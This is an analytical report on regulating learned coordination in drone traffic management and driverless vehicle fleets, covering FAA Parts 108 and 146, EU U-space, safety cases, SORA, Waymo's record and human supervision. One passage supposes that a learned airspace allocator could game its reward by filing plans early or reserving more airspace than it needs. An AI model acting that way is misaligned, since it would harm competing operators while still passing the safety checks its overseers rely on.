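In the United States, a supplier can currently serve drone operators only after the FAA issues a letter of acceptance tied to specific waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing this arrangement with two new sets of rules, Part 108 for drone operations beyond visual line of sight and Part 146 for the data services that support them.

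Under Part 108, drones could make deliveries, spray crops or survey land at up to 400 feet without a separate waiver. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorization. A company with a small fleet and lower-risk flights would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. A company with more, heavier or faster drones would need a certificate, and the FAA would examine its operation in detail and require it to have a safety management system. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once.

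The drones, which could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test its design against industry consensus standards, and the FAA would accept its airworthiness on that basis. The fact sheet includes no separate test for learned components, so the evidence required about a network's training would depend largely on which standards the FAA accepts. Meeting those standards could be easier than meeting DO-178C, or about as hard if they refer back to it.

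Part 146 would cover automated data service providers, the FAA's term for a group that includes UTM suppliers. These providers would keep drones apart by comparing their plans and monitoring whether they follow them. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that providers would need certification as "air agencies", the category that includes flight schools. The FAA would require their services to undergo vetting and testing and conform to consensus standards, and providers would have to keep records of test data and software revisions. An operator could provide the service for itself, but NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, notes that the operator would have to go through the same approval process.

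Traffic service companies welcomed Part 146. Amit Ganjoo of the supplier ANRA Technologies called it "the missing regulatory link for UTM" in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*. ANRA would sell the services that the rule regulates, so its support is unsurprising. But the rule would fill a gap, because a shared service affects all operators' flights, not just those of the one operator a waiver covers.

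The FAA does not appear to have published the final rule as of 5 December 2026. Two days earlier, Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. By law the FAA has until 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. It has already missed an early April deadline, which was set by an executive order according to DLA Piper's *FAA Proposes Comprehensive BVLOS UAS Regulatory Framework* (2025). The final text may differ from the proposal, especially on right of way.

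### Who has to give way

Small drones in the United States now have to yield to all other aircraft. The FAA proposed to reverse this in some places. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a drone under Part 108 would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these conditions applied:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B or another approved device.
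- The encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The drone is over an area in the highest of five population categories.

The rule would simplify a learned policy's task because, in most low-altitude airspace, the policy would have to avoid only aircraft that broadcast their position. A receiver detects those much more easily than a camera does. Pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast would have to avoid the drones themselves.

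More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters said that crewed aircraft could not practically yield to drones, and that rules that change from place to place would confuse people. The National Agricultural Aviation Association said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Crop dusters share the airspace that delivery drones would use, and small drones are hard to see. If an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 20 metres per second are heading towards each other, a pilot who spots the drone 400 metres away has five seconds to react.

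Other commenters wanted the FAA to require every crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast its position, and some considered this the only workable way to reduce the risk. Interest in cheap portable devices was strong. A smaller group replied that drone companies should bear more of the cost and fit their drones with sensors that can detect any aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days and asked, among other things, whether suitable portable devices exist today.

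The FAA had criticised a similar 2022 recommendation from its advisory committee that crewed aircraft not broadcasting their position should yield to drones. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the FAA said the recommendation did not account for the limits of unequipped low-altitude aircraft, or for police and military flights that may switch off their broadcasts. The 2025 proposal appears to have the same weakness for any such aircraft outside the four exceptions.

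### U-space in Europe

The European Union's binding rules for drone traffic services, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664, have applied since January 2023. A member state can designate an area as U-space airspace after assessing its risks, and drone operators there must use four services.

| Service | What it provides | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Network identification | The identity and position of each drone in flight | Yes |
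| Geo-awareness | Airspace limits and temporary restrictions | Yes |
| Flight authorisation | Approval of a plan that does not conflict with others | Yes |
| Traffic information | Warnings about other aircraft nearby | Yes |
| Weather information | Forecasts and current conditions | If the state requires it |
| Conformance monitoring | Alerts when a drone leaves its authorised plan | If the state requires it |

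The regulation makes the first part of the agreement compulsory everywhere, since no drone may fly in U-space without an authorisation. Operators must also keep to their authorisations, but states can choose whether to require monitoring of this. A state would have good reason to require it for a fleet that uses learned policies, because monitoring provides the evidence that the policies can stay within a plan.

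Every provider needs a certificate from its national authority or, in some cases, from EASA. The applicant has to show that its data are accurate and timely, that its systems are secure, and that it has plans for emergencies. The regulation has no separate requirements for machine learning.

Europe also treats crewed aircraft differently. Where air traffic controllers do not provide a service, crewed aircraft entering U-space airspace must continuously make their position known electronically. In controlled airspace, controllers can close part of the U-space area to drones when a crewed aircraft needs it. A glider pilot in the United States could choose not to broadcast a position and give way to drones, while one in uncontrolled European U-space would have to carry a device. The European rule leaves far fewer aircraft outside the system, but it applies only in areas that states have designated.

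There seem to be few such areas. The number of U-space airspaces and certified providers in December 2026 is unclear, because each country designates its own airspace and national authorities issue many of the certificates. ANRA appears to have been the first provider to receive a certificate from EASA, only around the beginning of 2025, two years after the regulation took effect.

### Where learning could enter

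A learned system could take on several tasks in drone traffic management, and the regulator would see its mistakes in only some of them.

| Task | What the learned system would do | What a regulator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Predict how many flights will need a junction, and hold some on the ground | Very little |
| Allocating airspace | Decide whose flight gets the direct route | Overlaps, but not unfairness |
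| Replanning | Find a new route around a closed area | Overlaps with other plans |
| Tactical avoidance | Change speed or heading aboard the drone | Time outside the plan, and results of detect-and-avoid tests |

Forecasting is the safest place to start. Moolchandani (2023) analysed NASA simulations of air taxi services in which software delayed departures when demand for a location exceeded its capacity. If a learned forecaster predicted demand badly, flights would leave late or arrive in bunches, but the conflict check would still reject overlapping plans.

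A learned allocator could pass every safety test and still harm competitors. A policy rewarded for one company's deliveries might learn to file plans early, or to reserve larger blocks of airspace than its drones need. F3548 has no fairness requirements, though it requires suppliers to log information that could support such requirements later. The FAA has funded research on fair priorities, including CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model*, which simulated how operators submit plans and resolve conflicts between them.

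Replanning before take-off fits the agreement well. The learned planner proposes a route, and conventional software compares it with the other plans. This arrangement is much like a simplex architecture, with the conflict check as the monitor and staying on the ground as the recovery function. The check does not need to be learned, because engineers can write the geometry by hand and test it. Replanning in flight is harder, because a drone whose new plan fails the check is already in the air and still needs a route.

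Companies would gain most from learned coordination in tactical avoidance. In the delivery example, each flight holds a block for 80 seconds, so at most 45 drones an hour can pass through a junction at one height. Shorter blocks would raise that limit, but the 40 seconds of slack alone would keep it below 90. Drones that adjusted their speed in flight and stayed 100 metres apart could pass about every 7 seconds, or about 540 an hour.

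Reservations can therefore make learned coordination unnecessary while traffic is light. A company would want learned coordination once its reservations began to cause delays. A regulator could allow it by letting plans of equal priority overlap, which F3548 permits. But then the first part of the agreement would no longer apply, and safety would depend on what the drones do in flight. Xue and colleagues left overlapping plans out of their method because these would involve more advanced services such as detect and avoid.

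### Results from the Dallas suburbs

Companies have used F3548 in daily operations near Dallas. In July 2024, FAA (2024) announced that it had authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace using UTM, a first for the United States. Flytrex and Wing said in a Business Wire release that they had begun to exchange plans and adjust routes automatically.

Wing and Flytrex's results appeared in June 2026 in Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026). Between January and February, the companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around the towns of Little Elm and Wylie. Both flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, typically for more than 10 hours. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. The companies reported that the system deconflicted every plan and that there were no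 airspace conflicts.

These figures are good evidence that rival companies can coordinate their plans through separate services at this scale, but weaker evidence of safety. In F3548, a conflict is an overlap between plans, so zero conflicts would mean that the planning worked. The companies did not say how often drones left their plans or how close any two came in flight. Even if none came close, 8,000 independent flights without a collision would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the collision rate is below about one in 2,700 flights, or about one in 440 flight hours if the flights averaged 10 minutes.

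The results also don't show whether learned policies can keep to the agreement, because the companies did not describe the software that plans and flies their routes. Under this approach they would not have to describe it, as long as they published conformance records, which a regulator needs most if it has not examined the policy. FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that F3548 should support deconfliction and monitoring among several suppliers, but that monitoring each operator's conformance over many flights needed more work.

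According to GAO, the FAA concluded in the 2025 proposal that industry can effectively govern many aspects of a UTM system itself, since the companies in the Dallas operations had committed to a common standard. But those companies had all chosen to take part and had a strong interest in success, which may not be true of every operator under a national rule.

### Aircraft that no plan covers

The agreement does not protect a drone from aircraft that never joined it, such as a police helicopter, a crop duster or a hobbyist's drone. It also gives little protection when a participant suddenly leaves its plan. Suppose a warning takes five seconds to pass from one drone through both their suppliers to another. If the two drones are flying toward each other at 20 metres per second each, they get 200 metres closer in that time. In a storm, many drones could need new routes at once.

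UTM's supporters can reply that it was meant to provide only part of the protection against collisions. ASTM describes F3548 as covering one part of a safety case, the separation of participating drones from one another, and leaves the rest to other technologies. Onboard detect-and-avoid systems would handle the remaining encounters. If planning removed 99 percent of the dangerous ones, these systems would have to handle only the other 1 percent.

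This division of labour is reasonable, but the remaining encounters are the hardest ones, and the available equipment has limits. In December 2025, Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable detect-and-avoid solution for drones. Hills can block its signal, attackers can jam or fake the satellite signals it relies on for position, and it cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Yet the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and most of them relied on ADS-B.

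Other sensors can find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but each has weaknesses. People GAO interviewed said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic noise, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups want drones to carry ADS-B and one other sensor, but one drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision worse. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas, and some commenters called even that too expensive.

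The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B because so many signals could swamp the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. A drone with an ADS-B receiver can therefore detect a distant airliner but usually not a nearby drone. Remote ID, the radio signal drones broadcast to identify themselves, was designed to help police find operators, and its range varies greatly between models. Work on adapting the ACAS collision-avoidance system to small drones is at an early stage, and the FAA has no long-term plan for the direct links between aircraft that could support it.

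The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in place by about 2035. But GAO reported in February 2026 that the agency had not set out specific actions, responsibilities or technical milestones for including drones. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the new rule and the waivers. GAO recommended that the agency develop such actions and start carrying them out, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

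## Approve the operator on a safety case: the road precedent

Traffic services, runtime monitors and tests of the network each reduce part of the collision risk, but someone still has to argue that together they make an operation safe. Road regulators increasingly ask companies that want to run driverless cars to set out this argument and its evidence in a safety case. The regulator then supervises the fleet in service and can stop it.

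A safety case suits learned policies because it can use whatever evidence is available. If nobody can trace a requirement to the network's weights, the company can rely on simulations, road trials or a proof about the software around the network.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to fly 20 delivery drones over one suburb using a learned separation policy. The figures in its safety case are hypothetical, except for the policy's near-collision rate, which comes from the Dallas simulation.

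| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The drones collide at most once in 10 million flight hours | The sub-claims and the assumption |
| Planning | Strategic deconfliction prevents 99 of every 100 near-collisions | Conflict-check tests and records of drones leaving their plans |
| Policy | Without planning, there would be one near-collision every 12 flight hours | Simulations, compared with flight records |
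| Recovery | Braking fails in one near-collision out of 10,000 | Forced recoveries in test flights |
| Operator | Staff notice if near-collisions increase, and suspend flights | Drills and audits |
| Assumption | Planning and braking fail independently | Analysis of shared causes, such as weather |

The first three sub-claims together give one collision in 12 × 100 × 10,000 = 12 million flight hours, so the top claim holds by a small margin. But the multiplication is valid only if the assumption is true.

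Suppose one flight hour in a thousand is stormy. In storms, the plans prevent no near-collisions, and braking fails in one of every 100. The drones then collide once every 1,200 stormy hours. The average over all flying is about one collision per 1.1 million hours, nine times the rate in the top claim. This could happen even if every test was accurate on the day the company ran it.

Counting collisions would be a slow way to find this mistake. If each drone flies 10 hours a day, the fleet flies 73,000 hours a year and would have a collision about every 15 years. But it would have about six near-collisions in its 73 stormy hours each year, compared with one every 16 years if the safety case were right. A regulator that received near-collision reports that included the weather could spot the faulty assumption within the first year.

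### Who has to show what

| Regime | Before deployment | After deployment | Who can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | The manufacturer shows an approval authority its safety case, safety management and tests | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety events | The authority, by withdrawing approval |
| Britain's 2024 Act (not yet fully in operation) | A company shows that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally; the operator of a driverless service gets a licence | The company keeps the vehicle up to that standard | The transport secretary, by suspending or withdrawing authorisation |
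| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own compliance with general vehicle standards | Companies report crashes and recall defective vehicles | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly through recalls |
| California permits | The manufacturer certifies its testing and operating conditions; a paid passenger service needs a second permit | The permit holder reports to the state | Either of the two state agencies that issue the permits |

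The UN's vehicle forum approved its rules in two votes on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that one was under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The other added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the 1998 version as a non-binding template that each country may write into its own law.

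The 1958 version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it would take effect in about a month, but a legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

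The regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. One requirement was that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer had to argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. The authority can examine the simulator and ask for demonstrations or more tests.

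Guidance on how to make the comparison with a human driver is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation should take effect. Under one proposed passage, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they applied the comparison, and authorities would not presume any one method to be better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different hypothetical drivers for the comparison.

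The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal in the places and circumstances for which it is authorised. For journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems on the way. One company could hold both roles.

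The UK transport secretary has broad power to stop a fleet. A single traffic infraction is enough to justify suspension, and an authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so one car's mistake could take all of them off the road. The transport secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while making enquiries. Under the ordinary procedure in a schedule to the Act, the company first gets notice and a chance to respond.

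Most of this is still to come; CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. An interim permit for driverless passenger services has been available since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver.

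In the United States, companies don't need federal approval before using an automated driving system. Sidley found no federal regulation specific to automated driving as of March 2026. NHTSA relies on crash reports, which it has required from companies since 2021, and on its power to investigate defects and order recalls.

California also requires approval before deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry paying passengers. The DMV can act faster than the federal recall process. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

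None of these regimes appears to have a separate test for coordination between automated vehicles. Two driverless cars could each have a good safety case and still meet in a narrow street and wait for each other indefinitely, without any collision. Britain comes closest to fleet-level oversight, because the transport secretary must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform as a group. But the ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard, deal with each vehicle's own behaviour. Under them, a vehicle should be predictable and interact safely with all road users, which would include other driverless cars, but they don't cover what two driverless cars should do when they meet.

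### The crash record of a driverless fleet

The best crash evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo has since published similar results for more than 100 million miles.

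The human comparison came from crash records in the cities where Waymo operates, adjusted for the areas its cars drive in. This is much fairer than a national average, which would include rural highways, but the comparison group still includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain and the UN require the standard of a careful and competent driver, which the Department for Transport says is higher than that of the average driver. Even a large improvement on the average therefore doesn't prove that a fleet meets the required standard.

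A separate study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Insurers recorded the human drivers' claims, which makes the comparison more credible, although Waymo supplied its own data. The injury figure is based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Two claims could occur by chance even if the long-run number were about seven, which would still be a reduction of more than 70 percent.

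The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same kinds of streets, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to less than one death in 56.7 million miles. The results also come from only one company, and the Department for Transport warns that others may do worse.

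They show even less about coordination, because nearly all the other vehicles on the road had human drivers. According to CTV News, the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, spread over more than two dozen major cities, or about 300 per city. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and 3 million in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. Even 700,000 robotaxis spread over 80 cities would be nearly 9,000 per city, so driverless cars would meet one another far more often than they did when today's crash data were collected.

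### When an update changes every vehicle overnight

Waymo's 56.7 million miles also span many software versions. A new version can reach every car overnight, and the old record applies to it only if the company can show that the relevant behaviour has not worsened.

The first step is impact analysis, in which engineers work out which claims in the safety case the change affects and which evidence they have to collect again. If the drone company changes only the colour of a warning on the operator's screen, most of its evidence still holds. If it retrains the network, any weight may have changed, so it has to repeat all the simulations behind the policy claim. It also has to recheck the planning claim, since the drones may leave their reserved airspace more often under the new policy. The braking tests may remain valid if the drones fly no faster than before.

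The next step is shadow running, in which the new version chooses actions while the old one keeps control, and engineers examine every case where the two disagree. Like EASA's shadow operations, it doesn't show how other vehicles would have reacted to the new version's choices.

In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a few vehicles and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This is better at catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose the company starts with 10 cars out of 1,000, each driving 200 miles a day. If the update causes a needless stop every 500 miles, the 10 cars will have about four on the first day. If it causes a serious crash every million miles, they will take 500 days on average to have one.

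It is also a poor test of how the vehicles coordinate. When 1 percent of the fleet has the new version, only about one in 10,000 meetings between its vehicles involves two updated ones, whereas every meeting does once the release is complete. The company could get more of these meetings by putting all the first updated vehicles in one district, but that would also concentrate any shared flaw there.

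Finally, rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one performs worse. The company has to keep the old version ready and install it while the vehicles are parked. It also has to check that the old version still works with current maps and services, which may have changed since the update.

A Waymo recall shows how a shared fault appears and how a company can repair it without bringing cars into a garage. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software in both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo installed a corrected version across the fleet between 20 December and 12 January, before filing a recall covering 444 vehicles in February.

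NHTSA did not have to approve the new version first, so Waymo could fix the fault quickly, but a company can install a bad repair just as quickly. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, and school officials in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after the company changed the software.

European practice involves the authority earlier for significant changes. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for judging whether an update affects an approved system, and to go back to the authority if it does. Britain plans to write that regulation into its own law, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. Some respondents told the Department for Transport that the safety principles should cover updates and require new authorisation after major changes. The department prefers to set out duties on updates in the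 conditions of each authorisation. For a learned policy, those conditions would need to define "major", because changing a few lines of the reward could alter the fleet's behaviour more than completely rewriting its map software.

### Argued risk for drones: SORA

Drone regulators already approve operators who argue that their risk is acceptable, using a more standardised method than the road one. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and European countries use it for flights in EASA's "specific" category. The operator describes the flight, works out two risk classes, and looks up the evidence those classes require.

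The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. A drone up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 6. The operator might reduce this to 4 by showing that most people are indoors and fitting a parachute. The air risk class runs from *a* to *d* and reflects how often the drone could meet a crewed aircraft. Low flights over a town usually start at *c*.

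Together, the two classes give an assurance level from I to VI. In this case it is IV. If the operator can show that local air traffic is light enough for class *b*, the level falls to III. The level determines how much evidence the operator must supply on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design, and who must check that evidence.

SORA's fixed tables make it easier to apply than a free-form safety case and should give similar operators similar answers. But SORA covers only the dangers in its tables. Its air risk class concerns crewed aircraft, so a high rate of collisions between drones would not raise it. SORA also measures risk per flight hour, which puts 20 drones in the same class as one. An operator with a learned fleet would have to add its own argument about how the drones behave together, much like the small safety case for the suburb.

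### Who writes the argument and who bears the risk

The main objection to this approach is that the company writes its own safety case. It chooses the claims, the simulator and the human driver used for comparison, and it holds most of the data. If the case is wrong, it may lead to injuries among pedestrians and people under the flight path, who never agreed to take part.

Critics can point to Cruise, which admitted in 2024 that it had sent NHTSA a false report on the San Francisco crash. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Britain's Act addresses this kind of dishonesty by letting the transport secretary demand documents and interviews, and by making it an offence for a company to respond with false information. The UN rules add audits of the manufacturer's safety management. These powers are less useful against an honest mistake such as the storm assumption, which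 an auditor might share.

Supporters of safety cases reply that no test before deployment could be conclusive, because showing a very low rate of deaths takes more driving than any trial can provide. The Department for Transport makes a similar argument against a numerical safety target. It expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

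The reply is right that driverless fleets can't operate unless the public accepts some uncertainty, but that doesn't justify letting a company expand as fast as it likes. Given the storm mistake in its safety case, the drone company would have about one collision every 15 years with 20 drones, but six or seven a year with 2,000. If the 2,000 shared the same airspace, there would probably be more, because encounters between drones increase faster than fleet size. A regulator could approve the first 20 based on the written argument and require a year of near-collision records that include flights in storms before allowing the rest.

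## Keep a human in authority over the fleet

A safety case usually relies on staff who notice trouble and suspend flights. Pilots' organisations go further and want people to make every operational decision, with AI systems only advising them. In a fleet, whether people can do this depends on how many vehicles one person can actually control.

### The pilots' case

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. In comments to Halldale, it cautioned regulators against giving AI systems even limited authority over safety-critical operations, given how mature the technology is now.

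*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by ECA and the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), proposes that an AI system offer a pilot several options, explain how it selected them and show its confidence in each. The pilot would choose one or none, start the action, and be able to override any automation that uses the system's output. The two bodies also want controllers to be able to audit, adjust and challenge AI outputs.

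ECA and IFALPA first argue that as long as pilots and controllers are responsible for the result of a decision, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. If a person and a machine share the decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and the person may start choosing whatever avoids blame. For instance, a supervisor who doubts an AI system's route might accept it anyway, because a crash after an override would look like the supervisor's fault.

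The second argument is that people cope better with situations nobody planned for. An experienced pilot can improvise, while an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop responding or produce a fabricated answer without warning. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport, an independent decision-maker whom technology cannot replace.

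American pilots' groups have made related objections. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) called a European plan to reduce cockpit crews "a gamble with safety", according to AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*. Daleo reported in *Flying* that ALPA and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also fear that the FAA's proposed drone rule, Part 108, would increase the risk to crewed aircraft.

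These groups have an interest in keeping pilots employed, but that does not make their arguments wrong. If learned systems build up a good record, the argument that the technology is immature should weaken, but the argument about responsibility would remain because a good record does not determine who is accountable for the next accident.

The pilots' position, applied strictly, would rule out most learned coordination in flight. The drones in the Dallas simulation chose speeds far too often for a person to compare options. Human approval would be more practical for plans made before take-off. A fleet of 20 drones making 20-minute flights needs one new plan a minute, so a person could approve each plan but not study it for long.

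### What regulators would ask of a supervisor

The FAA's proposal gives people a smaller role. It would require companies with an operating certificate to have flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security. Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the proposal as making the supervisor the "final authority" over all the company's drones and giving the coordinator "tactical oversight".

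Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that certification does not suit the operations it has in mind, and explains that the agency expects mostly autonomous flights with little or no involvement from the person supervising. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) says the rule would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company.

According to Autonomy Global (2025), the proposal would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, in normal conditions and in emergencies. This lets the number of aircraft per coordinator vary with the drone and the route, but a company would need some way to show how many aircraft a coordinator can safely manage in an emergency.

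EASA's ideas for Level 3, its highest level of automation, include two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, the fleet operates on its own and a person steps in when alerted. Under delegated oversight, an independent system takes the person's place. That system would do much the same job as the monitor in a simplex architecture, and it could respond to 20 drones at once.

Both forms have to be reconciled with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use. Remote oversight fits if the person has enough time and information to act. Delegated oversight is harder to fit, because Article 14 refers to natural persons. EASA may have some leeway, since aviation rules only have to take the Act's requirements into account. A person could, for example, set the independent system's limits and keep the power to ground the fleet.

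### One person and twenty drones

Suppose each of 20 drones needs three minutes of a supervisor's attention every two hours. One supervisor would then be busy for 60 of every 120 minutes. If the calls come at random, a drone waits one to two minutes on average. Based on workload alone, the company could argue for up to 40 drones per person.

Now suppose a storm makes all 20 drones call for help at the same time. The supervisor helps the first immediately, the second after three minutes and the last after 57. If each drone can hover for 20 minutes on its remaining battery, 13 of them run out of power before their turn.

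For *N* drones, *m* supervisors and *s* minutes per call, the longest wait is:

(⌈*N*/*m*⌉ − 1) × *s*

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The table applies this to the 20 drones.

| Supervisors | Share of time busy on an ordinary day | Longest wait if all 20 call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 57 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 7% | 6 minutes |
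| 10 | 5% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 2.5% | None |

If a drone can safely wait only six minutes, the company needs seven supervisors, or about one for every three drones. That would remove much of the saving from automation and leave each supervisor with nothing to do for 93 percent of an ordinary shift, which makes it harder to stay alert. ECA and IFALPA themselves warn that people who rely too much on automation may neglect their own senses.

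The company could instead bring in extra people when calls increase, but they need time to arrive and understand what is happening. It could also make the drones better able to wait, for example by having them land at the nearest approved site if nobody answers. The drones need a fallback like this anyway, because the radio link can fail. The FAA's proposal would require operators to have procedures for a lost link.

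### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

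In January, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo said that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

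KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both later described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which overstates the number of cars. That figure is roughly the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

The city's records show how the delays affected other people. This timeline combines Waymo's account with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

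| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
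| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city of incidents with driverless cars reach their peak |

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline's queue was separate from the cars' queue, but Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both. SFMTA also reports long hotline calls during an emergency in June 2025, so the power cut does not fully explain the problem.

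Stopping the service took nearly an hour from the start of the surge and did not clear the streets, where even an empty car can block an ambulance. Some published pictures show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. According to an essay from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, workers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote help treats each car as independent of the others.

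The surge is an example of common-cause failure. It is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, but when hundreds of cars designed to do this meet dark signals at the same time, they overload the people who answer. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

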